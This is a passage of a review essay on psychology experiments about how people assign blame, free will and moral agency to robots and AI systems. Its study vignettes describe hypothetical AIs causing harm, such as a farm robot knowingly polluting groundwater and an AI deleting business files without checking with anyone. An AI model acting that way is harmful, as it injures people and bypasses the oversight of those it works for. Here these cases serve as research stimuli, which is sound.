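For the human Alice, a was 0.204 and b was 0.372. For the four machines taken together, a was 0.334 and b was 0.216, so harm counted for more and intention for less. Zhang and colleagues then let the weights vary with the machine's agency and experience. Agency changed the formula, but experience had no reliable effect. The published weights give these predictions for wrongness:

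| Case | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, no intention | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Severe harm, fully intended | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Median harm and intention | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Giving the machine more agency made a severe accident seem less wrong and deliberate harm seem more wrong, which is closer to how people judged the human. Averaged over every level of harm and intention, the gap between the machine and human formulas was 0.0675 for low-agency machines and 0.0298 for high-agency ones, or about a quarter and an eighth of a point on the five-point scale that participants used. Agency therefore removed more than half of the gap, but the gap was small to begin with, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure.

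Zhang and colleagues found that experience made no difference, but their results leave room for a modest effect in either direction. They estimated the weights in two ways, first by pooling all the ratings and then by allowing each person their own baseline, and kept only the terms that were statistically significant both times. No term involving experience met that standard. In the pooled version, experience increased the weight of harm by 0.089. In the other version, the estimate was −0.127, which could be due to chance.

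The same rule also makes the result for agency look simpler than it is, because it removed a term by which agency lowers the weight of intention. With that term restored, agency leaves the weight of intention almost unchanged at the median level of harm in the pooled version, and reduces it in the other. The reliable part of the finding is that, in both versions, agency made people give less weight to harm when an act seemed unintended.

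It is also unclear which abilities were responsible. To check whether the descriptions had worked, the study measured agency by ratings of self-restraint, telling right from wrong and memory, and experience by ratings of fear, awareness and personality. These ratings did not cover planning or any bodily sensation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that guilt, regret and remorse, though part of experience, might affect moral judgment much as agency does.

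### The same decision by a human, a company and a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) measured blame and wrongness separately. They told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Some participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and others read that Jarvis did not. The season was either dry, and many people fell ill, or so rainy that nobody did.

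Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected people's judgments far more than what kind of agent Jarvis was. With the other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for 19% of the variation in judgments of wrongness and 22% in blame. The kind of agent accounted for almost none of the variation in wrongness and about 4% in blame. People blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee, except when it had not known about the pollution and nobody fell ill.

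This robot is closer to an agent that can choose but cannot feel than the robot in the choice-capacity studies, which could do neither. Participants still blamed it, and how much they blamed it depended on what it knew, much as it did for the human. This suggests that people can blame an agent without seeing it as capable of thirst or pain. However, Stuart and Kneer did not ask whether participants thought Jarvis could feel, and calling the robot "he" in the story may have encouraged some of them to think so.

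They also asked about guilty mental states (*mens rea*). Participants attributed knowledge to all three agents about equally. When they had the option of saying that the robot "knew" in quotation marks, or merely had information, they did not shift to this more cautious wording. Participants had already read in the story whether Jarvis knew, which makes these answers less surprising. Their answers about desire are more informative, because the story did not mention any wish to pollute. The three agents again scored about the same, all below the midpoint of the scale.

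Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when its decision made people ill than when it did no harm. The difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is truly responsible. If so, a low blame score for a machine may reflect a search for someone else to blame, and would be weak evidence of how capable the machine seems.

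### What the robot understands

In a companion experiment with 347 people, Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* used the same farm scenario but varied the robot's abilities. The simplest version has concepts for potatoes, dollars and yield, but none for pollution or human health. The middle version also has concepts for pollution and human health, can hold a conversation, and forms and tests ideas about what people are thinking. The most advanced version also has something like emotions. For example, it learns "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor. All three know there is a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater, and all three use the fertiliser anyway.

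People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two and saw it as less reckless, but they judged its action about as wrong. The robot's abilities accounted for 13% of the variation in blame and less than 1% of the variation in wrongness. This fits an earlier finding by Voiklis and colleagues, described by Stuart and Kneer, that people base judgments of wrongness on consequences and prohibitions, and blame on the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose. Zhang and colleagues' results for wrongness therefore may not apply to blame.

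A robot that registered distress when its battery ran low drew no more blame than the version without emotions, although such distress is at least a rough counterpart of thirst. But Kneer and Stuart added emotions only to a robot that already understood human minds, so their study does not show how emotions alone would affect blame.

The experiment also does not isolate planning. All three robots manage the fields, but they differ in whether they understand what they are putting at risk. None of them has an impulse to restrain, so self-control does not vary either. An experiment by van der Woerdt and Haselager, which Stuart and Kneer also describe, comes a little closer to testing self-control. Participants blamed robots more when they seemed to fail through lack of effort than when they seemed to lack the ability. Effort and restraint both concern what an agent does with its abilities, though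 they are not the same.

People also thought the farming company that owned the robot was more reckless, and its decision to use the robot more wrong, when the robot was the simplest version. The difference in blame fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart take this as a sign that blame moves from owners to sophisticated machines. A simpler explanation is that the company made a worse decision, and so deserved more blame, when it put a machine with no concept of pollution in charge of fertiliser.

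### A machine with a name and a hobby

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, looked for a shift in blame more directly. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as a photo app that labels pictures of African Americans as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI about 8% on average. People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

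These answers also allow a rough comparison of agency and experience. When Joo entered both into one analysis, each extra point of perceived experience (on a seven-point scale) went with about 4.1 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with only about 1 for each extra point of agency. Joo's questions about experience covered emotions and personality, not bodily sensations, and most people gave very low ratings. The study is also correlational, so people who already blamed the AI may have described it in more human terms. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that only planning and control matter.

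The other two studies were experiments. In Study 3, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays guitar, has situational awareness and can make intentional decisions. The rest read only about "the AI" or "the algorithm". Participants again divided up 100% of the responsibility:

| Party | Plain description | Tony |
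|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The AI's share rose and the company's fell, as Joo expected, but the evidence for both changes is weak. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in one direction, and gave p values of 0.04 and 0.045. Ordinary two-tailed tests would double these to 0.08 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The shares also had to total 100%, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's.

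Joo removed that limit in Study 2 by having 163 people rate each party's fault separately on a seven-point scale. They read about an AI that either gave high-status staff priority for vaccines or censored important news. In one version of the vaccine story, the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man with a dog, who likes coffee and *Star Wars*. Ratings of the AI's fault rose from 2.4 to 3.0 when it had a description like this. Ratings for the programmers and the company also rose slightly, though not significantly. So people can blame the AI more without blaming the company less. Blame may only seem to shift from the company to the AI when a questionnaire makes people divide a fixed amount.

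Neither experiment shows whether agency or experience raised the blame, because the descriptions raised both. In Study 3, perceived agency rose by 0.49 standard deviations and perceived experience by 0.90. Tony's awareness and intentional decisions suggest agency, while his love of fun suggests experience, and nobody read about one without the other. Statistical analysis cannot fully separate the two afterwards, because people who see more agency in Tony will often see more experience in him too. Tony also has a name and a sex, which could make him easier to blame without changing what people think he can do. Separating these explanations would require something like the four versions of Alice, with questions about blame.

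In Study 2, people blamed the humanlike AI more than the plain one, but they liked and trusted the two equally.

### From intelligence to good intentions

A description that mentions only planning may lead people to infer other traits too. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British, who judged an AI or a man called Tom. The studies tested whether people who learn that an agent is more intelligent also take it to be more moral.

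In the most relevant studies, Myers and Everett defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has. This definition is close to planning and doesn't require the goals to be good. They then asked about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair).

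Participants inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from an agent's intelligence. In Study 2a, with 353 people, intelligence accounted for 50% of the variation in perceived moral competence and 16% in perceived moral motivation. In Study 2b, 362 people rated an agent before and after a breakthrough that made it far more intelligent. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. When a further 365 people were asked directly what such a breakthrough would change, they again expected both moral competence and moral motivation to improve.

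The inference about competence is fairly reasonable, since an agent that understands the world better may also understand its moral rules better. The inference about motivation is harder to defend. Myers and Everett cite the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goals. They accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training.

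This spill-over is a problem for any claim that planning alone drives blame. Suppose that people blame a delivery robot more after reading that it plans its route far ahead. They may do so because the robot now seems able to foresee a collision. But they may also have concluded that it knows it ought not to hurt anyone, and blamed it for ignoring what it knew. Myers and Everett did not measure blame, so their studies don't show how much each belief would contribute. The second belief could even reduce blame, because people might judge a robot less harshly after an accident if it seems to care about pedestrians.

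The spill-over may also extend from agency to experience. Participants credited a machine that was better at achieving its goals with concern for others, and Véliz would say that concern requires feeling. If people agree with her, describing a machine's planning could make it seem more able to feel, even if the description doesn't mention feelings. An experimenter who wants to isolate planning therefore has to measure beliefs about the machine's other abilities or specify those abilities in the story, for example by saying that the robot plans well but doesn't know that hurting people is wrong.

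After the breakthrough in Study 2b, trust in the AI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom hardly changed. But when people estimated the change directly, they expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Such an AI might be more willing to do good and also more able to do damage. A rise in trust is therefore a poor guide to what people think a machine could do wrong, and an even worse guide to how much they would blame it.

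### How these results fit the wider research

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) reviews 36 studies of what leads people to see machines as moral agents. The factors include human-like behaviour, the observer's age and culture, and the setting, such as a military or high-stakes one. Overall, the review describes machines as having "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. Joo's results fit that description, since even Tony got less than half as much responsibility as the company.

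Tok and colleagues also note that researchers developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency only recently and have seldom used it, so their review also counts signs such as blame. This is sensible for finding out whether people treat machines as moral agents at all, but it does not help explain why people blame them. If blame is the evidence that people see a machine as a moral agent, that perception cannot also be an independently established reason for the blame. Kneer and Stuart partly avoid this circularity because they varied what the robot could understand before they asked about blame.

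### When the machine cannot pay

Although people may assign a machine a share of the blame, it cannot pay compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens to that share when the law does not recognise it. In the study, 199 people in the United States acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Each person judged two of four cases, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business files. After learning some legal tests of fault, including whether a party had taken reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm, they divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

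Among the 190 participants with complete usable answers, 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. One assigned it 65% of the fault because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". This is a complaint about a lack of restraint, although the same facts could also suggest poor foresight.

People who credited AI with more planning and self-control were hardly more likely to give it a large share of fault. The correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.11 for pain and pleasure, and neither was distinguishable from zero. This counts against a strong link between people's general view of AI and their verdicts. But it is only weak evidence about the link between perceived planning and blame, because Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about the AI systems they use in daily life, not the one in the case. They also measured agency with only two questions,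 whose answers did not agree very closely.

Next, participants learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, and they divided the fault again among the other three parties. Three participants had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were quite different. The table shows who would pay if the loss came to $100,000 and each party bore its own share:

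| Participant | Victim's fault | Deployer pays | User pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant assigned all of the AI's fault to the deployer. The second increased everyone's share proportionally. The third increased the victim's and the user's shares by more than the second did and reduced the deployer's, so the victim would receive $15,000 less than under the first participant's verdict.

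How often fault shifts to the victim or the user when the AI is taken off the list depends on how the AI's share should be reassigned. One standard is that the deployer should take on all of it. Judged that way, some of the AI's share was wrongly moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). Another standard is that everyone else's share should rise in proportion, and the victim or the user received more than that in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). Choosing between these standards is partly a moral question about whether a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

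Blaming a machine can therefore change who pays damages, even though the machine itself pays none. The danger is greatest under contributory negligence, which denies victims any compensation if they are even slightly at fault. A juror who shifts one percentage point of fault from the AI to a blameless victim would eliminate the award.

In the last stage, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed them the result as they answered. Few changed their verdicts enough to cross a legal threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 verdicts under rules with a sharp cut-off and in 3 of 131 under rules without one. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a victim should be able to recover the full award from any careless deployer or user, whatever that party's share of the blame. This would protect a victim when blame has moved from the AI to a user with no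 money, but not when it has moved to the victim. In 23 of the 97 verdicts, blame had moved to the victim and the user's share had not increased.

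## Experiments that vary whether a machine seems to feel

In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) tested something close to a comparison of two machines that behave identically, one that feels pain and one that feels nothing. His participants judged the two very differently. If only planning and self-control mattered for blame, participants should have judged both machines the same way.

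### Two thieves that behave alike

Shepherd asked 179 people online to imagine machines that look, talk and act so much like people that only something like an X-ray would reveal the difference. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and "consciously deliberate about what to do". Others read that the machines do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!". One machine, Sal, then notices that a man has left his wallet on a café table, and either steals it or returns it.

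On a six-point scale, agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 for the conscious machine and 2.97 for the nonconscious one. The difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for stories that differ by only a few lines. Answers about moral responsibility, and about whether Sal deserved blame or praise, followed nearly the same pattern. So people largely withheld blame from the thief that felt nothing, although it did exactly what the feeling thief did. Most could also picture such a machine, since 68 of the 94 people who read about the nonconscious Sal agreed that something without consciousness could behave just like a human being.

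The wording about deliberation is a problem because deliberating is a large part of planning and is neither a sensation nor an emotion. A reader who learns that Sal does not "consciously deliberate" may well conclude that he doesn't deliberate at all, and the answers suggest that many readers did. Shepherd also asked whether Sal had decided to take the wallet and was in control of his behaviour, and agreement with both statements fell along with agreement about free will. Under the Path Model, a machine that neither decided nor controlled what it did would get little blame, whatever it felt.

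Another of Shepherd's experiments varies consciousness and control together more openly. Jim, who has a neurological defect, punches a man in a bar, either with the hand he can consciously control or with the one he can't. Average agreement that he acted freely was above 5 when he used the hand he could control and below 3 when he used the other. But Jim can feel pain and anger in every version, so the experiment tests control and awareness, not the capacity to feel. It also shows that judgments about free will are an imperfect guide to judgments about blame. When Jim was described as violent and proud of his fights, and threw the punch with the hand he couldn't control, people tended to deny that he acted freely (2.91) but to agree that he deserved blame (4.23).

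### Emotion, sensation and reasoning

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall reused Shepherd's robots to try to find out which part of consciousness made the difference. In their first study, 324 American students read about either robots or people doing the same everyday things. One yells when a car door slams on its hand, another apologises for spilling water, and a third decides between two breakfast cereals in a shop. The students rated the robots lower than the people on free will, responsibility, emotion, sensation and reasoning. Saying that the robots had learned their behaviour, rather than been preprogrammed, made no difference to any of these ratings.

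The students also said whether they thought the robots had conscious experiences. Those who said yes attributed more free will and responsibility to the robots, but also more ability to plan, reflect and understand other minds. These beliefs go together, but the result doesn't show that one of them produces the others.

For the second study, Nahmias and colleagues therefore assigned 278 students to one of two descriptions, in which the robots either actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions or only appear to. Neither description mentioned deliberation, and the two groups did not differ reliably in how much reasoning they attributed to the robots.

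Participants rated the conscious robots 0.31 points higher for free will on a seven-point scale, a difference at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). They did not rate them significantly higher for moral responsibility.

To examine why the description raised ratings of the robots' free will, Nahmias and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the routes it might take. Each route runs through one belief about the robots. Its size is the amount the description raised that belief, multiplied by the change in free will ratings associated with each extra point of that belief when the other beliefs stayed the same.

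| Belief about the robots | Rise when described as conscious | Free will per extra point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social emotions such as guilt and pride | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions such as fear and joy | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.30, almost the whole effect. The description changed beliefs about sensation the most, but those beliefs had no reliable connection with free will once the analysis included emotion.

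This is decent evidence that emotion matters more than sensation for attributed free will. It has the usual weakness that the same students rated everything in one sitting, so someone who already thought a robot was free might have credited it with guilt for that reason. The analysis is not evidence that emotion matters more than *reasoning*, because Nahmias and colleagues included only beliefs that the description had changed, and beliefs about reasoning had not changed. They expect that people would see less free will and responsibility in a human whose reasoning was badly impaired.

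The four questions about sensation also covered an odd selection: hearing music, looking at art, smelling food and feeling how soft a blanket is. They left out thirst, hunger and pain, and suffering was classed as a basic emotion. A robot could lack all feeling for music and still be miserable with thirst, so the low weight of sensation in this study applies to thirst only by analogy.

Later scenarios varied reasoning directly. *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?* (Nahmias, 2019) describes futuristic robots and aliens that either had or lacked conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence. Whether people attributed free will generally depended more on conscious emotions than on conscious sensations or on language and intelligence. People were also more willing to attribute free will to aliens than to robots, and in related studies they rated dogs and dolphins close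 to adult humans.

The results for dogs are a reason not to treat free will as a measure of blame. If people see a dog as having nearly as much free will as its owner, something other than free will must explain why they blame the owner. As Weisman and colleagues suspected, "free will" may mean little more than moving without an outside cause, a description that fits an alien or a dolphin more easily than a robot.

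Nahmias similarly suggests that people may hold an intelligent robot without consciousness responsible even when they hesitate to say that it has free will. Blame would then depend mainly on agency, while emotion would matter more for free will. This reading is reasonable, but the study with 278 students can't establish it. A study of that size would miss a true effect as large as the one on free will about half the time, so feeling may have had a similar effect on responsibility that the study didn't detect.

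### An agent that cares

Nahmias and colleagues propose that people link freedom to emotion because they think a free agent must be able to care about things. On their account, things can matter to an agent only if it can feel how its choices turn out. It must be able to feel suffering or disappointment when an outcome goes against what it cares about, and joy or satisfaction when an outcome serves it. It probably also has to foresee such feelings while it is choosing. A moral agent needs guilt, gratitude and shame as well, because many of the things people care about most involve other people.

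A robot without feelings might compare options and reason as well as a person does, but nothing would be at stake for it. Nahmias and colleagues point to films such as *Blade Runner*, where clever robots start to seem free once they show fear, love or anger.

They turn to Chandra Sripada for a more exact idea of caring. On his account, a care is a basic motive that gives rise to many of a person's other aims. People want to keep their cares and feel a loss when these change. A care also ties a person's emotions to how things go for whatever they care about. Sripada's example is Paul, who cares about children in Sudan and so is likely to feel sadness and despair when things go badly for them.

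The proposal resembles Véliz's argument that moral agents must feel, but it is partly a claim about what ordinary people look for, which experiments can test. So far the support is indirect. The scale of social emotions, which predicted free will best, included two questions about whether the robots care what happens to themselves and to others. But it mixed these with questions about guilt, pride and embarrassment, and nobody varied caring on its own. Researchers could describe a robot that reliably protects strangers even when doing so harms it, state that it feels nothing, and ask whether it cares about them. If most people said yes, as Semler might, they would be looking for a kind of motive that need not be felt.

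Like Véliz's argument, the proposal gives thirst no special place. Getting a drink would matter to a robot that felt thirst, but the robot would still have no stake in whether an old man breaks his wrist on the way to the fountain. The proposal challenges the view that agency matters more than *experience*, but it gives little reason to rank bodily sensations higher.

### Losing money to a robot

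Sal and the aliens are imaginary, but *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) had people lose out in a game with a real partner. Forty-eight young Japanese adults each played against a human, a small talking robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, the player and partner separately chose to ask for more or give way. If only one asked for more, that one got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked, each lost 10, and if both gave way, neither got anything.

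The game was set up to disappoint. Kawai and colleagues told participants that earlier players had averaged 500 yen, which was false, and every partner asked for more in six rounds and gave way in four, in random order. Someone who asked for more every time would earn 340 yen:

(4 × 100) − (6 × 10) = 340

Participants then rated how responsible they and their partner each were for the shortfall. The difference between the two ratings showed whom each participant held more responsible. When the partner was the robot, participants who saw more experience in it held it more responsible (a correlation of 0.34), while those who saw more agency in it held it less responsible (−0.43).

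The negative correlation, which appears to reverse the usual ranking, has a fairly simple explanation. Nobody could tell whose choices had caused the poor result, so a player who thought the robot was good at planning may have assumed the mistakes were his own. Players who saw more agency in the robot did tend to believe less strongly that it had caused the result (−0.40). In the Path Model's terms, perceived agency mattered when people were looking for a cause, before they considered what the robot could have foreseen or prevented.

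The positive correlation is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with Joo's finding that perceived experience was associated with assigning an AI a larger share of responsibility. Kawai and colleagues suggest that a robot with emotions seems to act selfishly on purpose, or that it makes people uneasy and therefore more willing to fault it. But with 48 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.57. It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to robots, since the computer's correlation was 0.28 and only just missed significance.

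The timing of the ratings also raises doubts, because participants rated their partner's mind before and after the game, and the earlier ratings did not significantly predict responsibility. Annoyance at a greedy robot may have led players to believe both that it was responsible and that it had desires, rage or pleasure. In this sample the experience factor also included morality, which belonged to agency in the 2007 survey. Participants were asked about responsibility, which Kawai and colleagues admit can cover causation, blame and compensation.

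### How feeling and self-government suggest each other

When a machine is described as having feelings, people may assume it has other abilities that the description doesn't mention. Pauketat and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. After pilot studies of what people mean by autonomy and sentience, they wrote descriptions of Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks things up. An autonomous Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, stops its calculations and decides to read about wind. A sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content long afterwards. For each ability, they also wrote a matching description of a Corion that lacked it.

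In Experiment 1, 254 people read only that Corion had autonomy or that it lacked it. Those who read that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher out of 100, or 1.30 standard deviations. In Experiment 2, 256 people read only that Corion was sentient, for example that it enjoys a breeze, or that it was not. Those who read that it was sentient gave it higher ratings for autonomy, which covered abilities such as controlling itself and deciding its own goals, by about 37 points, or 1.64 standard deviations.

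Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience suggests autonomy more than autonomy suggests sentience. The figures 1.64 and 1.30 come from separate samples, and a rough calculation suggests that the gap between them could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). Experiments 3 and 4, with 741 and 1,451 people, give better support. They combined the two descriptions in every possible way, so each reader learned both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The table gives the carry-over in standard deviations, and the figures for these two experiments were converted from the published test statistics.

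| | Sentience raises perceived autonomy | Autonomy raises perceived sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Only one ability described (Experiments 2 and 1) | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Both described (Experiment 3) | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Both described (Experiment 4) | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The carry-over remains in the same direction but is much smaller. People apparently fill in what a story leaves out, and mostly stop doing so when the information is included. This is encouraging for researchers who want to study feeling and self-government separately, but it casts doubt on experiments that describe only one of them.

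Pauketat and colleagues also pooled 42 effects from the four experiments. Sentience changed people's reactions by 0.90 standard deviations on average and autonomy by 0.70. It would be a mistake to read this as showing that sentience matters more for blame, because blame was not among the seven outcomes. These were perceived autonomy, perceived sentience, general mind, two measures of moral concern for AI, the harm people expected from AI, and support for banning advanced AI. (Participants did read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, but the ratings did not cover whether it deserved that.)

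The average also hides differences between judgments. Sentience had a much larger effect than autonomy on how much mind people saw in Corion, but autonomy more consistently made Corion seem threatening, raising expected harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience raised expected harm in only one of the three experiments that varied sentience. It is unclear from these data which would affect blame more.

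Beliefs about agency can affect beliefs about feeling in subtler ways. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, described a humanoid machine that was either deterministic, so that the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour, or indeterministic, so that the same inputs might produce different behaviour. In their first study, agreement that the machine had a conscious mental life averaged 2.54 out of 7 for the deterministic version and 4.17 for the indeterministic one. The question had mentioned conscious decisions, so a second study asked only about seeing colours and having emotions. The gap remained (2.71 against 3.98), though it was smaller in a third study (3.08 against 3.71).

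Determinism also lowered ratings of free will, choice, moral knowledge and responsibility. Statistical modelling suggested that it affected attributed consciousness through one or more of these, but the data could not show which. Attributed consciousness may equally have influenced beliefs about moral knowledge. Or a machine that always does the same thing may just seem mechanical, and so less of a mind in every respect.

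People distinguish free will from consciousness, however. Björnsson and Shepherd also described machines whose behaviour the makers either could or could not predict and steer. In the third study, participants rated the steerable machines about one point lower on free will than the others (2.91 against 3.90), but no lower on consciousness (3.56 against 3.38).

### Three explanations

One explanation of Shepherd's result is that people regard feeling as a condition of responsibility, so they think a machine without it cannot deserve blame, however well it plans. Another is that people take feeling as a sign of a fuller mind, and so infer that the machine also has planning, self-control and moral understanding. The wording of the descriptions may also have unintentionally implied agency.

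The wording probably explains much of this. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, argue that in ordinary use "consciousness" mostly concerns being awake, being aware and exercising control, and that only philosophers use it to mean that there is something it is like to be in a state. Their *Supplemental Materials* list "deliberate; intentional" among the dictionary senses of "conscious". If a story calls a thief "nonconscious", many readers may therefore conclude that he didn't mean to steal.

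Comparing the robot studies suggests the same conclusion. Shepherd's descriptions mentioned deliberation, and describing a robot as conscious raised ratings of its free will by about 1.4 standard deviations. Nahmias and colleagues left deliberation out of their descriptions, and the effect was about 0.24 standard deviations, roughly a sixth as large. The studies differ in other ways, since Shepherd asked about a particular theft or good deed and Nahmias and colleagues asked about robots in general. The students in the second study also seem to have been hard to convince, because describing the robots as conscious raised attributed sensation by less than a point. Still, the difference is large enough to suspect that mentioning deliberation may account for some of Shepherd's effect.

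Corion provides the best support for the idea that feeling signals a fuller mind, because it seemed more self-governing when it took pleasure in a breeze. The second study by Nahmias and colleagues fits this idea less well. In that study, feeling made robots seem to have a little more free will but did not reliably change how well they seemed to reason. If that small effect is real, feeling adds to the impression of free will in a way that apparent reasoning does not explain, and emotion is the most likely source.

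People probably don't have to think a machine can feel in order to *blame* it, since they blamed Stuart and Kneer's farm robot, though some of them may have assumed that it could feel. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a capacity for guilt or concern may make people somewhat readier to blame a machine that can already plan and restrain itself.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

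Suppose that a delivery robot knocks down the old man, and each version of the story specifies whether the robot can look ahead and stop itself, whether it can feel guilt and concern for people, and whether it feels thirst when its cooling water runs low. Combining these gives eight versions. All eight should describe the robot as knowing that it is wrong to hurt people, and none should use the word "conscious". Participants would rate blame separately from cause, wrongness and free will, and then say what they think the robot can do, as a check that they accepted the description.

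If people blame only agents that can feel, they should put very little blame on the robot that could have stopped but feels nothing, even when they fully accept that it could have stopped. To test whether people just take feeling as a sign of other abilities, further groups would read stories that leave out what the robot can foresee and control. If they do, feeling should raise blame a good deal in those stories and hardly at all in the complete ones. Rerunning Shepherd's story with and without the phrase about deliberating would be enough to test the suspicion about wording.

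An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations requires about 280 people on each side of a comparison. Comparing feeling and unfeeling robots among those that can stop themselves would therefore take about 560 people, and the full experiment, with all eight versions, about 1,120. The same numbers would allow a direct test of thirst, by comparing robots that differ only in whether they feel it.

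## Surveys of how people rate existing AI systems

Researchers invented Sal and Corion and chose their mental abilities, but people already have opinions about ChatGPT, Alexa and self-driving cars before any researcher describes them. The 2007 survey included only one real machine, the robot Kismet, which scored moderately on agency and very low on experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human, in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*.

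### Fourteen machines among animals and a corporation

The 975 participants were American adults, recruited to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26 entities, and answered eight questions about each one on scales from 0 to 100. Every score is the average of two questions:

- Agency: how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control.
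- Experience: how far it can feel pain, and how far it can feel pleasure.
- Moral agency: how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.
- Moral patiency: how wrong it would be to harm the entity, and how far it deserves moral concern.

This agency score leaves out memory and communication, so it measures planning and self-control more specifically than the 2007 factor does. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the AIs, with the adult human's average for comparison.

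| Score | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (22) | Cicero, a game-playing program (39) | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner (5) | Jennie (17) | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23) | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car (55) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba (18) | Jennie (36) | 95 |

Participants rated every AI as having more agency than a rock but less than an ant or a cat. They rated Cicero about the same as a toddler. They rated ChatGPT no higher than the rock on experience.

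Ratings of moral agency did not follow the same order. Participants rated Sophia (a humanoid robot), Replika (a companion chatbot) and Wysa (a mental health chatbot) higher than any animal except the chimpanzee, and the Tesla car about level with the chimpanzee. They rated Wysa above the cat on moral agency even though they rated it below the ant on planning and self-restraint.

The corporation scored far above every AI on both agency and moral agency, but low on experience. AIs show a weaker version of this pattern, and Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may come to see them more like corporations as the technology advances. However, people who rate a Tesla car may be thinking of the company that made it, just as people who blame a company may be blaming its managers. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot fully separate views of a machine from views of its makers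 and owners, although a further analysis suggested that this does not explain their results.

### How agency and experience predict moral agency

Ladak and colleagues used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one score from others. For the AIs alone, the result was:

moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

The analysis also allowed each participant's and each AI's ratings to be somewhat above or below this line. A ten-point increase in agency was associated with a 2.8-point increase in moral agency, and a ten-point increase in experience with a 2.6-point increase. If only planning and self-control mattered, the weight for experience would be close to zero.

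Another analysis included all 26 entities and let the weights differ between AIs and everything else:

| Ratings | Weight of agency | Weight of experience |
|---|---|---|
| AIs, analysed alone | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| AIs, analysed with the other entities | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Other entities | 0.42 | −0.01 |

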